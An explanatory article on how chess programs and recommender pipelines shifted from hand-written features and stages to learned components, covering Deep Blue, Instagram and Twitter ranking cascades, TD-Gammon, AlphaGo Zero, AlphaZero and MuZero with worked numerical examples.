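# From expert-written task breakdowns to self-learning systems: chess engines, recommenders and the growth of AI capabilities

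## How expert-written chess programs and recommenders divided up their tasks

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. A recommender is a program that chooses which posts, products, videos or advertisements to show a particular person. For decades, engineers built both by splitting the job into smaller parts, giving each part its own method, and writing or adjusting those methods by hand. Dividing a job into parts is called task decomposition. The decomposition is expert-written if people specify the parts, and learned if the parts come from training, which automatically adjusts a program to fit examples or feedback.

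Learned components have since replaced many of the expert-written parts of chess programs and recommenders, though not all, and the change has become a standard case in arguments about how AI capabilities grow and how predictable that growth is. Two examples of the older approach are Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the kind of multi-stage recommender that runs on Instagram and Twitter.

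### Scoring a position and looking ahead

The basic design of a chess program goes back to Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) showed why this is infeasible in practice. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves to about 10^120. Shannon proposed instead that the program look a few moves ahead and use a formula, called the evaluation function, to score the resulting positions without looking any further.

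Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted 0.5 for each pawn with certain defects, such as doubled pawns (two pawns of one colour in the same column, where the front one blocks the other), and added 0.1 for each legal move. Each term was White's total minus Black's. The number of doubled pawns is called a feature, a measured property of the input that the program uses to decide, and the 0.5 is its weight, which sets how much the feature counts. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as his own rough estimates.

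Suppose White is a pawn up but has one doubled pawn and an exposed king. Shannon listed an exposed king as a weakness but didn't include it in his formula, so the penalty of 0.7 used here is invented. With everything else equal, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, slightly in Black's favour. If an expert thinks 0.7 is too harsh and lowers it to 0.3, the score becomes +0.2. A program playing White would then choose this position over an even one instead of avoiding it.

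Search, the other half of the design, means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth the minimum of its three outcomes. Those minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move, which has the highest. Minimax search repeats this alternation of maximum and minimum to any depth.

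Alpha-beta search reaches the same choice with less work. On Shannon's example it can run as follows:

1. The program scores all three replies to White's first move and finds that the move guarantees +1.
2. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it scores gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse. White already has +1 in hand, so the other two replies no longer matter and the program skips them.
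3. It does the same with the third move as soon as it meets the reply worth −6.

The program has scored five positions where minimax needs nine. The general principle is that a bad move needs only one refutation, as Hsu (1999) put it in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*. The saving grows quickly with depth. With 30 moves at every turn, a search of four plies (a ply is one move by one side) has 810,000 end positions, and alpha-beta scores only 1,799 of them if it tries moves in the best possible order. With the worst order it saves nothing, so chess programmers put much effort into rules for guessing which moves to try first. According to Hsu, a program with good ordering can search about twice as deep as plain minimax.

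The standard design also included quiescence search, which follows captures past the normal depth limit until the position settles. Otherwise, the program might score a position halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly nine points ahead and the score is meaningless. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Quiescence search multiplied the number of positions to examine by two to four, whereas four extra plies could multiply it by a thousand.

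### What IBM put into Deep Blue

Deep Blue kept Shannon's division of labour and enlarged every part. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a computer with 30 general-purpose processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. During the 1997 match, the machine averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every line of play about 12 plies deep.

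Deep Blue's chips recognised roughly 8,000 patterns and added up the values attached to them. Some patterns were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others were elaborate. Shannon had noted in one line that rooks belong on open files, and the chips expanded this into a table of 192 entries for each colour. For every file, the chip looked up the entry that matched a combination of five factors: whether an enemy pawn stood there (2 cases), how well the enemy blocked or guarded the file (4), whether the rook's own side had a pawn on it (2), how many rooks stood clear of their own pawns (3), and how close the file lay to the centre (4). Each entry held a basic value, plus settings for how much the same rook should add to the danger around a nearby enemy king. The chip then scaled the king-safety part by the amount of material left on the board, so it shrank towards the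 endgame.

The IBM team also wrote rules by hand for how deeply the program should search. Strong human players calculate very deeply when one side's moves force the other's, and the team wanted the machine to do the same. Because extending the search after every forced move would make it grow without end, they used a system of credit. A forcing or forced move, such as the only legal way out of check, earned credit in units as small as a quarter of a ply. The program extended the search only when one side's credit passed a threshold of 2. A side with 2.5 got one extra ply, and a side with 3.25 got two. The program tracked credit separately for White and Black, and an extension for one side reduced the other's credit by the same amount. Hsu reports that with these rules, the search reached about 40 plies along forcing lines.

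Deep Blue's opening book held about 4,000 positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin did most of the work on it by hand, with help from three other grandmasters, and Deep Blue checked each position in overnight runs. Beyond the book, a second mechanism used 700,000 grandmaster games to give a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that strong players had chosen often, recently and successfully. It also took account of commentators' exclamation and question marks. For endgames, the team supplied databases covering every position with five or fewer pieces. These parts seem to have mattered less in the six-game match against Kasparov than their size suggests. None of the openings prepared specially for him came up, and only one game approached an ending that needed the databases.

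### How the machine improved between two matches

Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, in February 1996, but lost the match by 4 points to 2. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), Kasparov studied the program's play after that first game, identified weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, because the machine had gaps in its chess knowledge and a human opponent who can learn during a match will aim for them. For the rematch, he prioritized chess knowledge on the chip over speed.

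Campbell and colleagues report that they judged the search acceptable and spent most of the following months on the evaluation function. It grew from around 6,400 features to more than 8,000, and several of the new ones addressed specific problems seen in the 1996 games or in test games against Benjamin. The number of chips also rose from 216 to 480, so the rematch could not isolate the effect of either change. The relative contributions of search and knowledge to the eventual victory remain in dispute.

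*What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (*The New York Times*, 1997) reports that Benjamin joined the team full-time in August 1996, played position after position against the machine and filled notebooks with its mistakes. The programmer Joe Hoane turned the notes into code. Benjamin noticed that whenever a pawn exchange could open a file for a rook, Deep Blue made the exchange too early. The fix was to award points for the rook's placement while the file was still closed. In the published design, a pawn that may be able to capture an enemy pawn counts as half-transparent, and the rook behind it gets about half the value of an open file. This is presumably the same fix or a similar one. Campbell and colleagues call the feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. This is the builders' own judgement, and they don't report replaying the game with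 the feature switched off.

When a grandmaster saw an error, a programmer found the term responsible and the team changed it. Few later systems allow this kind of explanation. Hsu made the weights individually adjustable from software, and the team changed some of them between games of the rematch. The arrangement also divided the work among the people. Hsu remarked that he did not have to play chess well himself, only to know whether a feature was important.

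This arrangement made the machine slow to improve. Preparing for the rematch took 15 months. Engineers could change a weight in software, but adding a new pattern required a new chip. An earlier machine of the same family could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which make a draw much more likely. The team's software patch slowed the whole system and caused errors where hardware and software met. In early 1997 a fault in the new chip made the search register queens that were not on the board, and the repair took two weeks. Above all, 8,000 weights were too many to set well by hand. Campbell and colleagues wrote afterwards that the tuning was far from complete.

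The team had tried some automation. One tool looked for features whose exact weight made little difference, because the team thought such features needed more context to be useful. The team also applied a learning method that fits weights to experts' preferences to the weights for pawns sheltering the king. The method showed that the experts had consistently set these weights too low, and the team raised them before the rematch.

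Chess programs were also limited by what experts could put into words. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, asked the grandmaster Walter Browne to judge a position that looked equal. Browne said White was winning because White controlled more space. When Friedel counted the squares and found the same number for each side, Browne replied that some of them did not count. Years later the former world champion Max Euwe gave Friedel the same verdict and explanation. Neither man had defined space in a way that a programmer could code, though both could use it to judge a position.

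### Five questions to ask of any system

Systems differ in which of their parts people wrote. We can compare them by asking who supplied each system's objective, inputs, intermediate steps, search procedure and training examples. The answers for Deep Blue are as follows.

| Part | What Deep Blue had | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win the game; an adjustable value for a draw | The rules of chess; the team set the value of a draw to suit the opponent and the match |
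| Inputs | The board, read through about 8,000 patterns | Engineers and grandmasters |
| Intermediate steps | Values for king safety, pawn structure and so on, combined into one score; opening book; endgame databases | People wrote most features and set most weights; two automated tools helped; computation produced the endgame databases |
| Search procedure | Alpha-beta with credit-based extensions | Engineers |
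| Training examples | Very few in the strict sense; 700,000 recorded games guided the choice of opening moves | Human players |

In a learned system, training fills some of these rows. The program being trained is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights often start out random, and training changes them in many small steps, each of which brings the output closer to a target. Nobody specifies what the middle layers should measure, so the network can end up with intermediate features that no person wrote.

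The training target may be a known correct answer, such as the move a grandmaster played. In reinforcement learning, the program instead gets a reward for the outcome, such as +1 for a won game, and training makes the choices that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the system generates examples for this training by playing against itself, so it needs no record of human games. Developers can also replace a program's hand-written parts with learned ones gradually, one part at a time, as the developers of the chess engine Stockfish later did while keeping its alpha-beta search.

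### Measuring playing strength

Comparisons between chess programs use the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only differences in rating carry meaning. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the expected score of the stronger player is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a rating gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64, so the stronger player should score 64 points in 100 games. A draw counts half a point, so 46 wins, 36 draws and 18 losses would give that total. The official table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, also lists 0.64 against 0.36 for gaps of 99 to 106 points. An older FIDE handbook text, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables. The two differ slightly at larger gaps; at 400 points, the formula gives 0.91 and the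 current table 0.92.

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from results. Deep Blue scored 3.5 of 6 points against Kasparov, about 58 percent, which corresponds to a lead of nearly 60 rating points. Hsu put Kasparov's rating at around 2815 and the machine's performance at about 2875, but warned that six games are too few for the figure to mean much.

Even with a larger sample, an Elo gap can mislead, because it reflects results against particular opponents, and a program can gain points against one group that it would not keep against another. In 40 games against commercial chess programs, small versions of the machine scored 95 percent, which put them 300 to 500 points ahead, depending on the formula. Hsu rejected this gap as a measure of real strength because his chips had won by repeatedly exploiting the same positional weaknesses in those opponents.

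### Why recommenders work in stages

Chess programmers cut off lines of play because there were too many to examine closely. Recommenders have the same problem with candidates, so the builders of large recommenders passed the candidates through a series of filters, each more careful than the last. This design is called a staged pipeline, or cascade.

*Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025) describes a cascade that starts with an inventory of q₀ items. Stage 1 applies a model to all of them and keeps q₁, stage 2 applies another model to those and keeps q₂, and so on, usually with fewer items left after each stage. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (2025) adds that each stage runs a more compute-intensive model on fewer documents. If scoring one item takes c₁ units of computation at the first stage, c₂ at the second and c₃ at the third, a request to a three-stage cascade takes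 q₀c₁ + q₁c₂ + q₂c₃ units in total.

Suppose a three-stage pipeline starts with a million items and keeps 1,000 after the first stage and 50 after the second, and its three models use 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute per item. The pipeline then uses 1,000,000 + 100,000 + 500,000 units, or 1.6 million. Running the best model on every item would use 10 billion, about 6,000 times as much. The compute figures are invented, but the cuts are realistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives nearly the same numbers for search engines, from millions of documents to about 1,000 and then about 50, and puts the time for the last stage at 10 to 50 milliseconds. At that rate, the last stage would take between 200 and 1,000 seconds to process a million documents for a single query.

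Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a working product whose pipeline has four stages with different inputs and goals. Explore is the page where Instagram suggests posts from accounts a person may not follow.

The first stage, retrieval, picks candidates from billions of posts using several sources, including hand-written rules such as "take what is trending" and a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a post. Training pushes the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the post. Since the second network needs no information about the user, the system can process all posts in advance and later look up those whose lists are nearest to a given user's. However, this model cannot use features that involve the user and the post jointly, which Meta's engineers say are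 usually the most powerful.

A light ranking model then scores thousands of candidates. It has the same two-part structure but is trained to predict which posts the next, heavier stage would rank near the top. That heavier stage takes only the 100 best candidates, so it has enough compute to use the joint features. It estimates the probability that the user will click, like, or ask to see less of each post. To get a single score, a formula multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results for welcome actions such as clicks and likes, and subtracts the result for a request to see less.

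Suppose the weights for a click, a like and a request to see less are 1, 2 and −5. A post with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02 scores 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.30. A second post, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.01, scores 0.35 and ranks higher. If an engineer cuts the weight of a like from 2 to 0.5, the scores become 0.225 and 0.20, and the first post ranks higher. In the last stage, hand-written rules remove possibly harmful posts and can also keep two posts by the same author from appearing in a row.

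Like Shannon's evaluation function, the value formula is a weighted sum of features with weights that people can adjust. But its terms, such as the probability of a like, come from a trained network, whereas anyone can count doubled pawns on a board. In the five-part scheme, Meta's engineers wrote the objective, the division into stages and many of the rules, and training on users' behaviour determined much of what happens within each stage. The engineers also describe hundreds of adjustable parameters, which can be set by hand or by an automatic procedure that tunes them on live users and sometimes needs more than a month to settle.

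Twitter described a similar pipeline in 2023. For each request, it drew about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions and scored them with a neural network of about 48 million weights, which estimated ten kinds of engagement. It then applied filters and rules for variety. The pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day. Each run took 220 seconds of processor time, spread over many machines so that the user waited less than 1.5 seconds. Ranking every post was impractical because the full pool was more than 100,000 times as large as the set the network scored.

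When a recommender works in stages, no later stage can recover an item that the first one missed, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out. If each of three stages keeps 90 percent of the items that a user would have liked best, and their errors are independent, only about 73 percent survive to the end. Twitter's *SplitNet architecture for ad candidate ranking* describes this problem in the company's advertising system. To save computing power, engineers had put two simple rule-based filters in front of the ranking models, and the filters threw out some valuable advertisements before the best model could score them. Because the engineers had added the filters one at a time, the stages were also poorly coordinated, and the system as a whole could make bad selections even when each stage met its own standard.

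This difficulty has outlasted the hand-written filters. *UniRec* (2026) observes that existing systems optimise two ranking stages separately, with different candidates, computing budgets and objectives, and proposes tuning them together. Putting a learned model in every stage does not by itself turn the stages into one system. Pipelines have also multiplied. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports more than 1,000 models on Instagram, spread across different parts of the app and the successive stages of each funnel.

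Recommenders have no equivalent of checkmate, so their builders judge a change by what users do. In a live-traffic test, or A/B test, randomly chosen users get the new system while others keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups' behaviour. At Instagram, an experimental model typically serves a small share of traffic alongside the established baseline. A company also has to choose which behaviour counts as success and how much extra computing power an improvement justifies. As a rule of thumb, Meta's engineers say that a 1 percent gain in time spent on the app might justify doubling the computing cost, while a 0.05 percent gain probably would not.

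## Self-play experiments in backgammon, Go and chess

Self-play is practical in board games because each game has a clear result, which a recommender lacks, and a computer can play thousands of games overnight. Researchers tried it long before Deep Blue, but no program that started from random play beat the best conventional programs in Go and chess until 2017. Over that period, several experiments compared self-play directly with human knowledge.

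### From checkers to backgammon

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a checkers program that followed Shannon's design of a search plus an evaluation function, and adjusted the function's weights itself. Samuel wrote 38 features in addition to a count of the pieces, and the program used 16 of them at a time. One copy, Alpha, learned while playing against another, Beta. At each turn, the program compared Alpha's score for an earlier position with the score a search now gave. If the score had risen, the earlier one had presumably been too low, and the program shifted weight towards the features that had favoured Alpha. Features that kept doing badly went to the back of a reserve list, and others took their place.

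Samuel set one part of the formula himself. The program needed a reliable intermediate goal toward winning, so he gave a positive weight to having more pieces. He noted that with a negative weight, it would only have learned to get better at "give-away" checkers.

After Samuel's checkers program had played 28 games against itself, observers called it a better-than-average player. Further progress depended on the features, and Samuel had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent new ones. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he reported that learning soon reached a plateau because the human-made list of features was inadequate. He had consulted some of the world's best checkers players, but most could not put their knowledge into words. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he concluded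 that the program had needed more from the experts, especially the reasoning behind their moves.

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, took the opposite approach with backgammon. His paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes a neural network that estimated White's chance of winning from a given position and chose the moves for both sides. Its input was little more than the number of pieces at each place on the board. The training method, temporal-difference learning, corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. If the network gives White a 50 percent chance and then, one move later, 60 percent, training raises the first estimate a little. At the end of the game, training uses the actual result in place of the next estimate.

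Tesauro tested his networks against Gammontool, a commercial program that a human expert would beat about 75 percent of the time. An untrained network won about 1 percent of its games. He also had an earlier program of his own for comparison, Neurogammon, which had learned from expert examples and used hand-written features. Together, his results fill a two-by-two table of win rates against Gammontool:

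| | Raw board only | Raw board plus expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert examples | 59.4% | 65% (Neurogammon) |
| Trained by self-play | 66.2% | 73% |

Networks trained by self-play scored about 7 or 8 percentage points higher than those trained on expert examples, and networks given expert features scored about 6 or 7 points higher than those given only the raw board. The network in the last cell was also larger than the best raw-board network (80 internal units against 40) and trained on more games (300,000 against 200,000), so the table is not a clean experiment. The comparison in the raw-board column is more careful because its networks used the same input encoding. The self-trained network in that column also won 55 percent of 10,000 games against the expert-trained one.

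Tesauro suggested that this was because a network that imitates experts can steer into the complicated positions experts like and then misevaluate them, whereas a network that learns from its own games is trained on the positions its own style produces.

The version that combined self-play with expert features became TD-Gammon. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving one piece to an exposed but promising spot. A few top players tried the different move that TD-Gammon's analysis favoured, and by 1995 the old move had almost vanished from tournaments.

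Researchers tried the same approach in Othello, Go and chess, but Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver described continuing disappointment that nobody had matched the backgammon result. Tesauro had given several reasons why backgammon might be unusually easy to learn this way. The dice lead the program into varied positions. Without dice, a program playing itself can get stuck in a narrow range of positions and develop a terrible strategy that works only there. Dice and the forward movement of the pieces also ensure that even random games end. Small changes to a backgammon position usually change the chance of winning only slightly, whereas in chess one misplaced piece can turn a win into a loss. Tesauro expected self-play in games like chess to need an artificial source of randomness.

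### Monte Carlo tree search and the first AlphaGo

The methods that had worked in chess did not work well in Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) dates the first major advance to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search appeared. Alpha-beta skips only lines of play that cannot change its choice. Monte Carlo tree search instead samples lines of play, returns more often to moves that have done well so far, and scores each move by the average of its results. It can miss a strong reply, and Plaat recalls that this shocked researchers who had grown up with minimax.

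Early Go programs ended each sample with a rollout, a fast game played to the end with partly random moves. They scored a position by the share of rollouts that a player won. Hand-written features guided both the search and the rollouts. These programs reached strong amateur level and then stopped improving for years.

AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks. A policy network gave each move a probability, so the search could concentrate on plausible moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A value network estimated who would win, and the program combined these estimates with rollouts. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. Plaat writes that experts in computer games had expected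 even grandmaster-level Go to be at least ten years away.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

AlphaGo still started from human games and used some hand-written features. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed both. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, also dropped the rollouts and merged the two networks into one. Its training repeated the following steps:

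1. The network receives the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and the colour of the player to move. It outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (361 points on the board and a pass), written p, and a value v between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows a path through the moves explored so far, adds one new position at the end and gets the network's output for it. The program then updates the average value of every move along the path.
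3. The program counts how often the simulations visited each possible move. These counts, turned into proportions, are the search probabilities, written π. The program chooses its move from them.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position from the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, using positions from the most recent 500,000 games.
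6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it takes over and generates the next batch of 25,000 games.

The loop improves the program because the search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training teaches the network to favor those moves, and a better network makes the next search stronger. TD-Gammon learned only from its own estimate of the next position and the game's final result, with no stronger search to copy moves from.

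The outcome depends heavily on which path each simulation takes. At every position s, the program picks the move a with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(total visits to all moves at s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value of the move so far, P is the probability that the network gave it, N is the number of earlier visits to it, and k is a constant that sets how much the program explores. U is large for moves with a high P and few visits, and it shrinks as visits increase.

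Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has visited them 16 times in total, so the square root is 4. With k set to 1 and invented values for the rest, the calculation looks like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 4 / 12 = 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 × 4 / 5 = 0.24 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.10 × 4 / 2 = 0.20 | −0.10 |

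The program follows B, even though the network rated A higher. If the new position at the end of that path has a value of −0.40 for the player choosing the move, B's average falls from 0.20 to 0.08. B's total drops to about 0.29 and A's rises slightly to 0.31, so the next simulation follows A.

After 1,600 simulations, the visits might be 400 for A, 1,120 for B and 80 for C, which gives search probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network had said 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training reduces this mismatch by minimising the loss

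l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network gave the position a value of 0.1 and the player won, the term is 0.9², or 0.81. The second term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and sums the results. In the example it comes to 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities equalled the search probabilities. The last term penalises large weights (θ stands for all the network's weights), which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

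Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero needed other sources of variety, as Tesauro had predicted. For the first 30 moves of each game, it picked moves at random in proportion to how often its search had visited them. It also mixed random noise, with a weight of one quarter, into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search. A limit of 722 moves ensured that even the aimless early games ended.

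### Which changes made AlphaGo Zero stronger

AlphaGo Zero began training from random play and completed 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and this speed later contributed to a dispute about how fast AI could progress. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48.

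This result cannot show which change mattered, because the two programs differed in their training data, inputs, networks and search. Silver and colleagues therefore ran narrower comparisons.

To compare self-play with human examples, a second network with the same architecture learned from games on KGS, an online Go server. This human-trained network ranked the professional's actual move first in 54.3 percent of positions, against 49.0 percent for the self-trained network. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-trained player overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger, despite being worse at predicting professionals' moves.

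The self-trained network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 in the paper's table, although the main text states the reverse. This comparison was less even, because the team gave winner prediction only a hundredth of its usual weight when training on human games, to stop the network from memorising the results.

The two networks had identical architectures, but their training data differed in more than its origin. The KGS games came from amateurs. For each position, the human data gave only the move played, while self-play gave the search's probability for every move. Self-play also produced new games throughout the run, so the amount of data differed. The experiment therefore shows that the whole self-play procedure beat imitation of this set of human games, but not how well a network would play if it had as many games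 by much stronger humans, with a search checking every move.

In a separate experiment, the team trained four different networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each one the same search. Replacing the plain convolutional network of the earlier AlphaGo with a residual network added over 600 Elo points. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every part of the board. A residual network also adds each block's input back to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. This residual network was also deeper, with about 39 layers against 12, so the gain reflects both changes.

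Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two, added about another 600 points. The combined network predicted professionals' moves slightly less well but estimated values more accurately. The team attributed part of the gain to saved computation and more of it to the shared training, which pushed the network towards features useful for both tasks. Merging the networks undid part of the task breakdown chosen by AlphaGo's engineers, who had given choosing moves and judging positions a network each.

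Neither change added any knowledge of Go, and the residual design came from image recognition. But people chose both changes, which together raised the program's rating by more than 1,200 points. For comparison, the final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated about 1,450 points above the program that beat Lee Sedol.

That final version used a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. In a tournament with five seconds per move, the programs received these ratings:

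| Program | Human games in training | Hand-written features and rollouts | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | No | Not stated | 3,055 |

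AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison, because it used the same type of network and the same learning and search algorithms as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-written features and rollouts. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, close to the 87 percent win rate that their rating gap implies. The human contributions were clearly not necessary for top play. They may also have held Master back, but the paper doesn't report whether Master trained for as long or used a network of the same size.

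The last row shows how much the program still depended on search. Without it, the fully trained network's rating fell by more than 2,100 Elo points, to slightly below AlphaGo Fan's. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one in 200,000 games against the full program. That estimate is imprecise for such a large rating gap, but the network had clearly not learned everything that search contributed.

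### Learning in a different order from people

The self-play games also show when the program learned particular ideas. After three hours it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games showed the fundamentals of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations.

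Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero came to understand ladders surprisingly late in training. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. The pattern is so regular that people learn it early and can follow it at a glance to the far side, where a single stone may decide whether the chase succeeds. The paper doesn't explain why AlphaGo Zero took so long, but a likely reason is that a ladder takes dozens of forced moves to play out and links distant parts of the board, which makes it hard to learn for a network that combines information from small neighbourhoods.

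A human teacher ranking lessons from easy to hard would have put them in the wrong order for this program. Someone who judged its progress by the basics alone would have underestimated it, and its overall rating would not have shown that it was weak at them. Researchers have since found weaknesses that persist in very strong Go programs.

### AlphaZero and the matches against Stockfish

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because its rules are the same everywhere on the board and a stone affects its immediate neighbours. In chess, by contrast, a pawn moves differently on its starting row, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and many games end in draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the method would also work for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

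The new program, AlphaZero, was simpler in some ways than AlphaGo Zero. It did not use the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board leaves the position's value unchanged. It updated one network continuously instead of waiting for each new version to win a test match, and it used the same search settings for every game except the amount of noise. Draws counted as 0, so the network's value estimate became an expected result. Despite these simplifications, AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero at Go by 60 games to 40, though it had far more hardware for training.

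In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, an open-source engine that had won the 2016 computer championship and followed the same basic plan as Deep Blue. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. It took so little time because 5,000 TPUs were generating games, so the four hours amount to about 20,000 chip-hours. The full chess run took nine hours and produced 44 million games.

The trained AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish, with one minute per move. It won 28 games (25 with white and 3 with black), drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64 points out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

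AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish. It could ignore most of the tree because its network guided the search. Silver and colleagues also suggested that averaging suits a neural network better than minimax does, because a network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta looks for extreme scores, so one large error can pass up the tree and decide the move, whereas averaging over thousands of positions tends to cancel such errors out. Earlier chess programs based on Monte Carlo tree search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs, so AlphaZero's strength seems to have depended on combining the search with the network.

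Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match. Stockfish had a fixed minute per move, so it could not use its rules for saving time for difficult positions. It ran 64 parallel threads with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which critics considered far too little. It had no opening book and was not the newest version, and the two programs ran on such different hardware that it was unclear what an equal contest would be. These conditions do not explain away AlphaZero's 28 wins without a loss, but they left the size of its lead uncertain.

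DeepMind repeated the test on a larger scale for the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and endgame databases. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

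These matches resolved most of the objections, but not the one about hardware. AlphaZero's estimated lead was also smaller. It scored 57 percent in the main match, which corresponds to a little over 50 Elo points, about half the 2017 gap. The two figures come from different conditions, and slower games end in draws more often, so the flaws critics pointed out may explain only part of the difference. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt the method as the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero.

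### MuZero and planning without the rules

AlphaZero was given the exact rules of chess and used them to work out the position after each move it tried in a simulation. Few practical problems come with such a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, a program that replaced the simulator with another learned component.

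MuZero's network has three parts. The first turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with any reward, such as points in a video game. The third produces move probabilities and a value from a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The search looks ahead by applying the second part repeatedly, without access to the actual positions that the moves it considers would lead to.

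Training feeds five consecutive moves from a real game through the model. At each step, it compares the predicted move probabilities with the search's, the predicted value with the game's eventual outcome, and the predicted reward with the actual one. The loss is the sum of these errors, so a hidden state does not have to resemble a chessboard or contain enough information to reconstruct one. Earlier learned models were often trained to predict every pixel of the next screen, and much of their capacity went into details that did not affect the choice of move.

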